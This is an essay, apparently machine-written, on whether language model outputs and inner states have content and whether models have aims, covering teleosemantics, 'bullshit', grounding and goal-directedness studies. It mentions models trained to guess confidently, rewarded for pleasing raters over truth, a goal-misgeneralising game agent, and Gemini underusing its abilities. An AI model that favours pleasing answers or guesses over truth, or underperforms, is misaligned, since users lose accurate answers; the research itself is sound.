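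Hanks has a fair point against Frege. Speakers normally use declarative sentences to assert things, so everyone has to explain why they don't assert a clause that begins with "if". But this is a question about what speakers are doing, and we can answer it without making assertion part of the clause's content.

### Idle sentences and working ones

Even if Hanks is wrong about each use of a sentence, he may be right that there would be no contents if nobody ever judged or asserted anything. García-Carpintero defends a similar view by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. Something depends *specifically* on a thing if it couldn't exist without that particular thing, and *generically* on things of some kind if it couldn't exist unless some things of that kind existed. He denies that each content depends specifically on an act of asserting it, but thinks that contents in general depend generically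 on assertions.

Money works in a similar way. A ten-pound note left in a drawer for years is still worth ten pounds, but it would be worthless if nobody had ever bought anything with such notes.

In section 43 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He doesn't say that the meaning is whatever a speaker is using the word for at the moment. English speakers have uses for "north" even if the sleeping guide has none, so his remark gives no reason to deny that her words have their usual meaning.

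In section 132, Wittgenstein says that the confusions that occupy philosophers arise when language is like an engine idling. He is talking about philosophy, not about people who recite or talk in their sleep, so the remark doesn't imply that every idle sentence says nothing. One of his examples, in section 350, is "It's five o'clock on the sun." People tell the time of day by the sun's position as seen from somewhere on Earth, and they have no way of applying this to the sun itself, though we may think we understand the sentence because its words are familiar.

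"Lisbon is north of Madrid" serves no purpose in the grammar book, but anyone who wants to use it elsewhere can do so with a map. "Five o'clock on the sun" has never had a use, so of the two, only it is a good candidate for having no content.

If this is right, single sentences can be aimless but a whole language can't. Suppose some creatures produce long strings of sounds but never use them to tell each other things, ask questions, make plans, joke or think. It's hard to see how one of these sounds could mean "bridge". The creatures couldn't have agreed on a meaning, because explaining what a word means is itself a use of language. Even if they tended to make the sound near bridges, this would only be a correlation, and the patterns among the sounds would fit many things besides bridges.

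Evolution might give the sounds a function, such as keeping the group together, even if none of the creatures had an aim. But then the sounds would still be useful for something. So the argument shows that a language needs uses or functions somewhere, but leaves open whether anyone has to have an aim.

The uses that give a sentence its content can be in the past. The inscription on a Roman tombstone still records who died, although nobody has grown up speaking Latin for centuries. If all the people disappeared and two language models went on sending each other English text, their first sentences would have as much claim to content as the inscription. But if the models gradually replaced the English words with new ones that had no function in anything they did, it would become harder to say what made a new word mean one thing and not another.

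### Language games with a machine

Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for language together with the activities that it belongs to. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people and language models play a new kind of language game, in which only the people uphold the rules. His account has three conditions:

- Only the person who receives the output enforces standards of correctness.
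- Only people are accountable for what happens.
- What an output counts for in practice depends entirely on what people do with it.

Fenoglio thinks these conditions hold however capable the model is, because taking part in the game requires a standing that other participants give you rather than an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that standing. Leighton argues that models already take part in linguistic practice, because they respond to correction and people can build on what they write, but he agrees that they don't treat their claims as commitments they can be held to.

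Fenoglio also says that meaning arises when people take up an output and interpret it. Leighton discusses a note that says "It's raining", which somebody scribbled absent-mindedly without wanting to tell anyone anything. A passer-by can still read it and go back for an umbrella. If his response gives the note its meaning, the note meant nothing until he arrived. But if the sky was clear when someone wrote the note, we would naturally say it was wrong from the start, even if nobody ever read it.

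It is better to say that the note has its meaning because people take up sentences of this kind. On this account, a model's unread sentence can be false for the same reason. People alone may still uphold the standards, as Fenoglio claims, but they don't have to apply them to each sentence before it can be true or false.

### Talk that is indifferent to truth

The man at the party who puts Lisbon north of Madrid isn't lying, because he has no idea where Lisbon is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls this sort of talk *bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, and that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The man wants people to think he is telling them about Portugal when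 he is trying to impress them.

In an article with the same title, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) argue that this notion fits ChatGPT better than the common talk of "hallucinations", which suggests that the model has misperceived something. They call talk *soft* bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about what he is doing, and *hard* bullshit if he does intend this. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit considers two possibilities:

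1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say what is true.
2. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing text, not accurate text.

They conclude that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth either way. They are less sure that it produces hard bullshit. They say its function is to imitate human speech, so if that function amounts to an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as an ordinary speaker with something to tell us. They accept that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

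The first possibility stretches the idea of indifference. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Hicks and his colleagues expect this reply. They point out that a rock doesn't care about truth either but isn't a bullshitter, and say ChatGPT is different because it produces text that looks like a series of claims. But the sleeping guide also produces words that sound like a claim, with no concern for their truth, and it would be odd to accuse her of bullshit, because nobody is trying to pass her words off as information. If the model has no intentions, only the people who design it, deploy it or pass on its answers can be trying to do that with its text.

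The second possibility depends on what developers train a model to do, and they can train it for accuracy as well as fluency. It also makes the charge very broad, since Hicks and his colleagues say ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, would rather have concepts for particular kinds of bad output or misuse than a blanket moral judgement.

Being indifferent to truth is also different from having no aim. The man at the party chooses his words to achieve a definite aim, while the sleeping guide has no such aim. A chatbot is more like the man if its training has given it a goal of pleasing its users, and a base model is more like the guide if it has no goals at all.

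Neither condition gives us a reason to deny that the sentence has content. The man's remark impresses people only because they understand it, and a listener who knows Portugal can tell him that he is wrong. When a chatbot writes that Lisbon is north of Madrid, its sentence also misrepresents where the cities are, whether or not anything in the system was trying to get that right. Hicks and his colleagues write that the problem with language models isn't that they misrepresent the world, because nobody designed them to represent it. That may be true of the models, but it doesn't follow that their sentences represent nothing.

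## What training makes a model's inner states for

Even if a model's sentences have their usual English meaning, no community of speakers has given meaning to its inner states. If a state's content depends on its function, as Millikan and Shea think, we need to know why training kept the state. Training might have kept it because it tracks cities and bridges, or only because it tracks the words people use for them.

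### Butlin on words and rashes

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that GPT-3, a base model from 2020, could represent the word "rash" but not a rash. He compared it with a kind of medical chatbot that companies hoped to build, which would ask patients about their symptoms and advise them what to do.

Butlin starts from the job of the whole system. Its parts get their functions from what they contribute to that job, so we can infer what they are likely to represent by asking what information the job requires. Suppose a patient tells the chatbot about a red patch on his calf. The chatbot's advice will probably be good if it has an accurate record of the patch, and bad otherwise. So the chatbot has a use for a state that represents the patch, even though it receives only text. GPT-3's job was to continue text in a likely way. Butlin thought this required it to represent only facts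 about language, such as which words had appeared and which words tend to follow them.

An obvious objection is that GPT-3 seemed to know a lot about the world. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test without any helpful context. Butlin replied that likely sequences of words tend to correlate with facts. GPT-3 might output that Richard I was king of England before John because it represents that fact, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred the explanation about sentences, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

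People could also use GPT-3 to answer questions about the world, but Butlin argued that this use doesn't determine what it represents. He held that only a system's *proper functions* do. An artefact's proper function is what its maker intended it to do, where this intention helped to make the artefact the way it is. An *expedient function* is a use that had no influence on its form. Turning screws is a screwdriver's proper function, and opening a tin of paint is an expedient one. Butlin argued that when we explain behaviour by what a state represents, we refer to a disposition that some earlier process of selection shaped, and a later use can't have shaped it.

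Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 was about the systems of its time. Developers now fine-tune chatbots to answer people well, so by his test, answering questions can be a proper function of a current chatbot. Whether the chatbot's inner states represent the world depends on what the fine-tuning rewards.

### Two conditions for being about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that a model can have states about the world even if it has learned only from text. Their title adapts the name of an older problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated with a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knew no language could look up any string of characters but would find only more characters. Language models work with vectors instead of characters, and it is just as unclear how vectors could be about anything except text.

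Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from teleosemantics:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, because a chain of causes connects them.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models meet the first condition because people wrote the text, and what people write depends on what they see and do. This causal link is indirect, but so are many of the links between our own thoughts and the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that people depend on others for only some of their information, while a model trained on text depends on them for all of it.

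The second condition is harder to meet, since a state may carry information about the world even if training didn't keep it for that reason. Their main argument appeals to fine-tuning, in which developers reward a chatbot for accuracy, among other things. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, then its success depends on how things are in the world. This holds even if the model is sometimes wrong.

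In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. Base models were impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what made a model's states about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything. A simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings even if a more complicated machine has none. This answers Grindrod's objection, because a small change in training can change what counts as success.

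They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, or it could track the situation and work out what people would write about it. Tracking takes up much less of the network, so training will tend to favour it. A state could then have the immediate function of helping to predict the next token and the further function of tracking the situation, much as the heart contracts to move blood. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states track the board although its developers trained it only to predict moves. They expect such cases only in limited areas, because most subjects have less strict rules than a board game.

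On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent the world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions. The developers didn't train the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Some newer systems do learn from the results of their movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could give the systems' states additional functions that concern the things they handle.

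### Sydney and Canberra

An invented example shows why the argument from text prediction is hard to extend beyond games. Suppose that 60% of the texts that name Australia's capital call it Sydney, and 40% correctly call it Canberra. For each text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of *q* and "Canberra" the rest, its expected loss, in units called nats, is

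L(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* = 0.6, so the best predictor gives each answer a probability equal to its share in the texts. The table compares this predictor with two others. The last column assumes that each model answers by picking a word at random according to its probabilities.

| Predictor | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Expected loss | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
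| Matches the texts | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Nearly certain of the popular answer | 99% | 1% | 1.85 | 1% |
| Nearly certain of the true answer | 1% | 99% | 2.77 | 99% |

The model that nearly always tells the truth has the highest loss, so further training would make it less truthful. Whenever the text wrongly gives Australia's capital as "Sydney", predicting "Sydney" results in a lower loss than predicting the correct answer, "Canberra".

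The best predictor has a state that makes it favour "Sydney". If training kept that state because it matches how often people write each name, then the state is correct, since people write "Sydney" 60% of the time. It isn't wrong about Australia, though it could be wrong about texts. Butlin takes this view of GPT-3, and the 60% figure supports it.

Real texts contain more clues, however. Suppose 30% of the texts are atlases, which always say "Canberra", while 60% are other texts that say "Sydney" and 10% are other texts that say "Canberra". A model that can recognise an atlas can reduce its expected loss to about 0.29 by predicting "Canberra" with certainty in atlases and assigning "Sydney" a probability of about 86% elsewhere. Training thus favours distinguishing careful sources from careless ones, and the model might do so with a state that tracks the real capital.

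But the model might equally have a state that tracks what atlases say. As long as atlases are right, the two states lead to the same predictions and the same loss, so training gives us no reason to choose between them. Othello-GPT is an easier case because its training games contained only legal moves, so the records always matched the rules.

In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make mistakes even if its training text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it has rarely or never seen, but any date will make a plausible sentence. The model can therefore produce a falsehood that nobody wrote, whereas in the Australian example it repeats one that people wrote.

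Kalai and his colleagues also explain why mistakes survive fine-tuning. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 30% chance of guessing a birthday correctly will score 0.3 points on average if it guesses and none if it says it doesn't know. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

Fine-tuning may still direct a model's states at the truth, because a guess earns its point only when it is right. A state that training kept for its lucky guesses could therefore be like the vervet monkeys' eagle call. On Millikan's theory, the state could represent the person's birthday even if it got the date wrong most of the time. When a base model invents a date, by contrast, the state behind it may have done exactly what training kept it for.

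### Whether raters' beliefs replace the facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also applies teleosemantics to models but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a base model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in ratings of the model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that facts about the world reach a model only through the people who supply its training text and ratings, who can easily distort those facts.

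Extending the example shows why this is a serious challenge. Suppose ten people rate a model's answers for accuracy, and seven think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each rater approves the answer she believes. "Sydney" then earns an average reward of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, so training favours "Sydney", even though the developers asked for accuracy and all the raters did their best to judge it.

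Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people's beliefs about such things are usually true, and that a state can have the function of tracking the facts even if training sometimes rewards a mistake, just as a frog's signal can have the function of tracking food even though frogs also snap at other things. But the frog's signal helped only when there was food, and a frog gets no benefit from swallowing a bead. The model was rewarded when the rater believed its answer, true or not, so it got its full reward for "Sydney". So when raters rely on memory, Millikan's own method suggests that the model's states are about what raters believe.

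The challenge is weaker if the raters look up the answers, and weaker still if no rater is involved. For example, developers can reward a model for writing a program that produces the right output. Somebody still has to choose the test, and a program can pass it without doing what they wanted. But nobody's opinion of the program affects the reward, so a state that survives this training may well have the function of tracking what the program does. A single model might therefore have some states about the world and others about people's opinions, depending on how its developers trained it on each subject.

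Even if the challenge succeeds, it doesn't show that the states represent nothing. A state that represents most raters as believing that Sydney is the capital would be wrong if most of them believed something else. So it would still have content, though not the content that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) attributes to such states in arguing that a model's activity refers to objects in the world.

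### Borrowed standards and missing contact

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics doesn't apply to language models at all. He says it became convincing because it explained animals like frogs. A frog that fails to detect flies goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers if the state is wrong. Training selects a model's states for producing suitable language. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. On Cojocariu's view, the rater is in contact with the world, and the model is connected to it only indirectly, through her.

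Having its standard of success set by someone else doesn't seem to prevent a system from representing things. Suppose a police officer trains a dog to find drugs by hiding packets and rewarding the dog when it finds one. The dog has no need for drugs, and the officer decides what counts as success, but the training can give the dog a state that represents the smell of the drug. Cojocariu could point out that the dog, unlike a language model, can smell the packet.

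He makes this point by distinguishing *causal ancestry* from *causal coupling*. If the fly disappears, the frog's detector stops firing, so the two are coupled. Real fires are among the causal ancestors of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out.

Cojocariu illustrates the difference by imagining people who settle on Mars and take an Earth-trained model with them. Their language soon changes along with their lives. "Outside" comes to mean a deadly vacuum, and people talking about the weather mean dust storms instead of rain. But the model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until developers train it on texts from Mars. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to another planet.

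The comparison partly works against him, because a map of Earth still represents Earth when it is on Mars. If the model's states represent the air outside as fresh, they may be right about Earth and wrong about Mars, but either way they have content. People's beliefs about distant places also go out of date without their noticing. And people can think about Aristotle, so not every state has to be coupled to what it is about.

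Cojocariu can reply that people who think about Aristotle have been in direct contact with many other things. A child has met cats before she learns the word "cat", and he thinks her words connect with the world because they become coordinated with such encounters. In his view, these encounters don't involve representation, and a system that has never had them can't make up for their absence by learning more language. The example of uranium doesn't answer this reply, since the people who learn about uranium from others have seen metals and stones for themselves.

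No one has yet shown that a system's states can be about distant things only if some of its other states are in direct contact with nearby ones. Teleosemantics doesn't include this requirement. It explains what a state represents by what the state carries information about and why selection kept it, and Cojocariu objects that this leaves something out. But he also describes the missing contact as a matter of experience and concern, so he requires much more than coupling. The settlers could connect the model to pressure gauges and train it on whether its advice kept people safe. Its states would then be coupled to conditions on Mars, but Cojocariu would probably say that the experience was still missing.

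### Identical models with different histories

If a state's content depends on its history, two identical models can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a developer who fills a new network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained chatbot exactly. They compare this network to Swampman. The network would write the same answers as the chatbot, but its states would represent nothing until further training gave them functions.

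They also imagine a network that was trained only to predict text but, by chance, has the same weights as a fine-tuned chatbot. If learning to predict text gave some of its states a function that concerns the world, those states represent the world in both models. Other states might represent something only because of fine-tuning, and so only in the chatbot. Both models could then answer "Canberra" by the same calculation, even though only the chatbot had a state about Canberra.

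This follows from the theory, and anyone who accepts the theory's conclusion about Swampman should accept this one too. But it makes content less useful to an engineer who wants to know why a model gets capitals wrong, because she would find the same fault in both networks and repair it in the same way.

### Functions that come from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that theories of what gives things their meaning should look at what people use a model for, instead of at functions that depend on the model's history. On this proposal, a system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A deployment function is an assigned purpose, in the terms used so far. For example, a chatbot that a company offers as a source of factual answers has the function of answering factual questions, even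 if its developers trained it only to predict text.

It is harder to see how the states inside the model could have such functions. Nobody intends a particular pattern of activity to do anything, because training produced the patterns and the engineers may not know they exist. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, but they did not know about the plates. The paper argues that forming plates was still a function of the minerals, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a state inside a model can have the function of carrying information about capitals if that is how it helps the model answer people's questions.

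This allows for error. Suppose a school uses the base model from the earlier example to answer geography questions. The state that makes the model favour "Sydney" matches what people write, so it does what training kept it for. But the school wants correct answers, and the state doesn't help the model give them. If the state's deployment function is to carry information about Australia's capital, it misrepresents the capital.

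Butlin would call the school's use expedient and say that it can't affect what the model represents. His account and the proposal differ on why we attribute content. Butlin wants to explain dispositions that selection shaped. According to the proposal, researchers who study the insides of models usually want to know how the parts contribute to the model's current use, so that they can predict and prevent failures. This seems true of many researchers. But if a teacher asks why the model says "Sydney", the most informative explanation is that it learned to match texts, most of which give that answer. That explanation comes from the model's training history, although the answer counts as a failure because of how the school uses the model.

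The proposal may also give users too much influence. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, considers someone who tries to find his way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. He is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. If his use were enough to make it a map of Brussels, misuse would be impossible. The same problem arises if a company deploys a chatbot to give correct answers and a pupil uses it to collect believable wrong ones for a quiz. Ruyant thinks the norms for using a model or map properly determine what it represents. Adding a similar rule to the proposal would exclude the pupil's use, but it would also require an account of who sets the norms when designers, companies and users want different things.

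Ruyant asks what a language model represents in the way that a map or a scientific model does. He concludes that it represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, rather than the world directly. On this view, its answers are mostly invented examples of such texts, and "Canberra" is an example of a suitable reply. A person who talks to a chatbot is therefore taking part in a fiction, although the text can have real effects when people adopt it as their own. Some states inside the model could still be about Australia, just as a novelist can have real streets in mind while the novel represents an imaginary city.

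### Whether the content is the system's own

Content that comes from deployment seems to be derived, like a fuel gauge's. Suppose a company switches its chatbot from answering questions to writing wrong answers for multiple-choice tests. The contents of the chatbot's states might immediately change, even though nothing inside it has. If everyone stopped using it, its states might have no content.

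But engineers decided what the gauge's needle would stand for, whereas nobody has to decide what a particular state inside the chatbot stands for, or even know about it. Researchers would have to discover what it stands for, and they could get it wrong. So the state's content depends on people's purposes, but not on anyone's interpretation of the state.

People's purposes also influence training, since developers choose what to reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that the resulting content belongs to the model. They distinguish how its states came to be about something from whether they are about it apart from anyone's interpretation. Similarly, farmers bred sheepdogs to herd by choosing which dogs would have puppies. But a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't depend on farmers having a use for it, and the dog would still see the sheep if all the farmers disappeared.

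If training works like breeding, people's choice of goal doesn't make the content derived. A fine-tuned model's states could keep their content even after its developers had forgotten about it. The model might still have no aims of its own, because this argument relies only on the functions that training gave its states. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a system's content is its own only if the system cares about getting things right, but that requirement would also exclude the frog's signal, which has content on Millikan's account.

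### Contents that match no human concept

The possible contents discussed so far, such as capitals, texts and beliefs, are familiar, but training might also give a state a function that no human concept fits. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because a model learns in an unusual way and may track whatever features help it with prediction or reward, even though people wrote its training text.

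Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give the example of a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could simply name. But it might cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for. We could perhaps learn the new category from examples, or find a concept of our own that comes close.

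They also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps improving its methods. It might start to combine distances, dates and political relations in a single layout, until people no longer recognised the results as maps. We then wouldn't know how the parts of a layout combined to mean anything, which is a larger gap than lacking a word for one category.

Language models probably have some states that are unfamiliar in a milder way. Suppose raters like answers that are true, confident and polite, and training keeps a state whose activity rises with how much a rater would like the answer. English has no single word for this mixture, but we can describe it well enough in a sentence. Training also pushes models somewhat toward human concepts. People use these concepts when they write, so a model will predict their use of the word "capital" better if it groups cities roughly as they do.

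It would be harder to defend the claim that a state has content nobody could describe even approximately. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks must explain how error is possible. A state with such content would therefore have to be correct in some situations and incorrect in others. If we couldn't tell these situations apart, we would have little evidence that the state represented something strange rather than nothing.

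A model's ordinary English could also have alien content behind it. Cappelen and Dever warn that a sentence's English form doesn't guarantee that a model uses it with its English meaning. They suggest that GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might express something about probabilities that can't be true or false. An alien meaning seems less likely for the sentences themselves if words can inherit their meaning from the people who use them. But a sentence can differ in content from the state that produces it. When a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia because its raters liked that answer, the sentence is false, but the state behind it may have correctly represented what the raters would like.

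## Whether present systems pursue aims with what they say

A state inside a model can have the function of tracking capital cities even if the model has no desires. But some of the views described so far require more than a function. If only a system with desires can have beliefs, for example, we need to know whether any present system has an aim of its own.

### Evidence of an aim

The dog that barks at the back door, and scratches if that doesn't work, stops once someone lets it out. A dog that barked there at four o'clock every day, even when the door was open, would probably just have a habit. The first dog's behaviour suggests three things to look for in a language model:

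- It produces an output because of what it expects the output to achieve.
- It persists when circumstances change, by finding another way to the same result.
- It keeps the same goal when someone words the request differently.

Psychologists test rats for the first of these. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then let it eat as much of that food as it likes. If it was pressing the lever to get the food, it now presses less, but if pressing has become a habit, it carries on. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast in people, whose goal-directed behaviour depends on how much the outcome is worth and whose habits are relatively insensitive to it.

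A test for aims shouldn't require that wording make no difference. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure, for example by describing a special treat, as when it suggested practical use. People have aims, and their choices shift in similar ways. A fairer test is whether a system keeps a goal through changes of wording that give no reason to drop it.

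### Why a training objective isn't the model's goal

Developers train a base model by lowering its loss, but this doesn't mean the model wants to predict text. Similarly, natural selection shaped people by favouring those who left descendants, but many people don't want children.

Training can also produce a goal that differs from the one the developers rewarded. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well, and also fitted a mere habit of running to the right, so the researchers could distinguish these explanations only by changing the circumstances.

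A base model's training gives it even less reason to seek results, because the training text is fixed in advance. Whatever the model predicts after "The bridge is", the next word of the bulletin stays the same. A prediction can't lower later loss by changing the text that follows, so training never favours a prediction for its effects.

In fine-tuning, developers reward a whole response, so an early sentence can help earn the reward through the later sentences it leads to. This could give a model aims, but it could also just give it good habits. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) think that models do have values, but in *Utility Engineering* they warn against confusing those values with the reward model used to train them. To tell whether a model has aims or only habits, we have to look at what it does once it is trained.

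### Inner representations without settled dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs and desires into whether they have inner representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They argue that models have inner representations according to a wide range of theories, because a model's states carry information about the world, help to cause its outputs, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of things such as colours, and come from a process of selection. They leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

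They don't think it matters much that a chatbot can only write. A person who did everything by text could still have beliefs and desires, and text allows for complicated plans. They cite a study in which models played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the split. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into steps, write code, run tests and try again when the tests fail, which looks like persistence.

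Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. An agent's goal comes from the user's prompt, and they say that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems to prevent an agent from having an aim. A waiter carries soup to table six because a customer ordered it, but getting it there is still his aim. Someone with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea and make one.

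A more serious worry is that an agent's behaviour comes from several sources, including its original training, its fine-tuning and the instructions of developers and users. If these conflict and nothing settles which takes priority, there may be no single aim that explains what the agent does. Models can also behave very differently after a small change to the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

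They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a different agent, so a model might want to win at chess on Monday and have no interest in chess on Tuesday. The other is that the model has a stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent support. Almost any answer might please somebody, so the goal explains little unless we can also use it to predict what the model *won't* do. It would help to find cases where a user would clearly prefer one answer but a habit learned in training makes another more likely.

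### Whether the aims belong to a character

Another explanation of the instability is that models play characters. "Simulators", a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a model trained on text to the laws of physics. These laws govern how a fox chases a hen, but only the fox aims to catch it. Similarly, a model that continues a story about a jealous prince may write out his schemes without scheming itself.

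Murray Shanahan and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. At the end, it names something that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A person playing honestly would have chosen one object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot keeps many possible characters open in the same way, and that the conversation gradually narrows them down.

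This reading and the view that a model has an aim of its own lead us to expect different results from some tests:

| Test | If the model has an aim of its own | If it only plays characters |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt gives it a character with the opposite aim | The old aim still affects what it writes, perhaps as reluctance or poor work | It pursues the new aim just as well |
| Someone runs it again from a point where the text hasn't yet revealed a plan | It usually heads for the same result | The results vary as much as the text so far allows |
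| The character in the prompt is bad at the task | It may still do the task well, if that serves its aim | It does the task badly |

The readings are harder to tell apart within a single conversation. If a model plays a keen chess player, then on either reading we should expect it to try to win. The readings are also nearly the same if each conversation creates a new agent, since the agent's aim on one reading is the character's aim on the other.

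Fine-tuning makes the difference smaller still, because it trains a model to play much the same helpful assistant in almost every conversation. We distinguish an actor from his part because he wants other things when the play is over. If a model always played one part, and no other goal affected how it did so, it would be unclear why the part's aims weren't the model's own. But if a slight change of prompt makes a model drop the part, we have good reason to distinguish the part's aims from the model's.

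### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a model can choose a word well before writing it. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They looked at the model's internal activity at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second, and found activity that corresponded to "rabbit" and to another possible rhyme, "habit".

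When they then suppressed the part of this activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", though it no longer rhymed. The chosen ending therefore helped determine the words that came before it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several studies in which models selected later words in advance.

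The result is evidence that a model sometimes writes a word because of what it leads to. The switch to "habit" looks a little like persistence, since the model found another way to rhyme. But it didn't restore the rhyme after the researchers added "green". This may only mean that they had overwritten its plan, and a poet might also fail to restore a rhyme if somebody could change her plan directly.

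In principle, a model could learn this kind of planning without fine-tuning. Poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model can predict the middle of a line better if it has worked out how the line will probably end. Learning to predict text could therefore produce something that works like a plan, even if training never rewards the model for carrying one out. In a base model, we might explain the same activity as a forecast of what a poet is about to do.

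If choosing a word for the sake of a later one is enough for an aim, then Claude 3.5 Haiku had an aim while writing a single line, but one that concerned only the text. The model used "rabbit" to complete a rhyme, and as far as this experiment shows, it would have succeeded whether or not the line was true of any actual rabbit. The pupil who recites "Lisbon is north of Madrid" to finish his exercise has a similar aim, which gives him no reason to care where Lisbon is. So planning within a text may be enough for a minimal aim, but success semantics needs aims whose success depends on how the world is.

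### Measuring how far models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues tested whether models fully use their abilities to achieve a goal. They gave eight models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained some random error, so it needed to take several.

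A model might build a poor tower because it can't estimate heights well or because it doesn't bother to. To separate these explanations, the researchers first tested how accurately it could estimate a single block's height when it had nothing else to do. They used this to calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it took the same care. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R**] − E[*R*₀])

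where E[*R*] is the model's average result, E[*R*₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[*R**] is the average result it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model could average 17, and it actually averages 16.5. Its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

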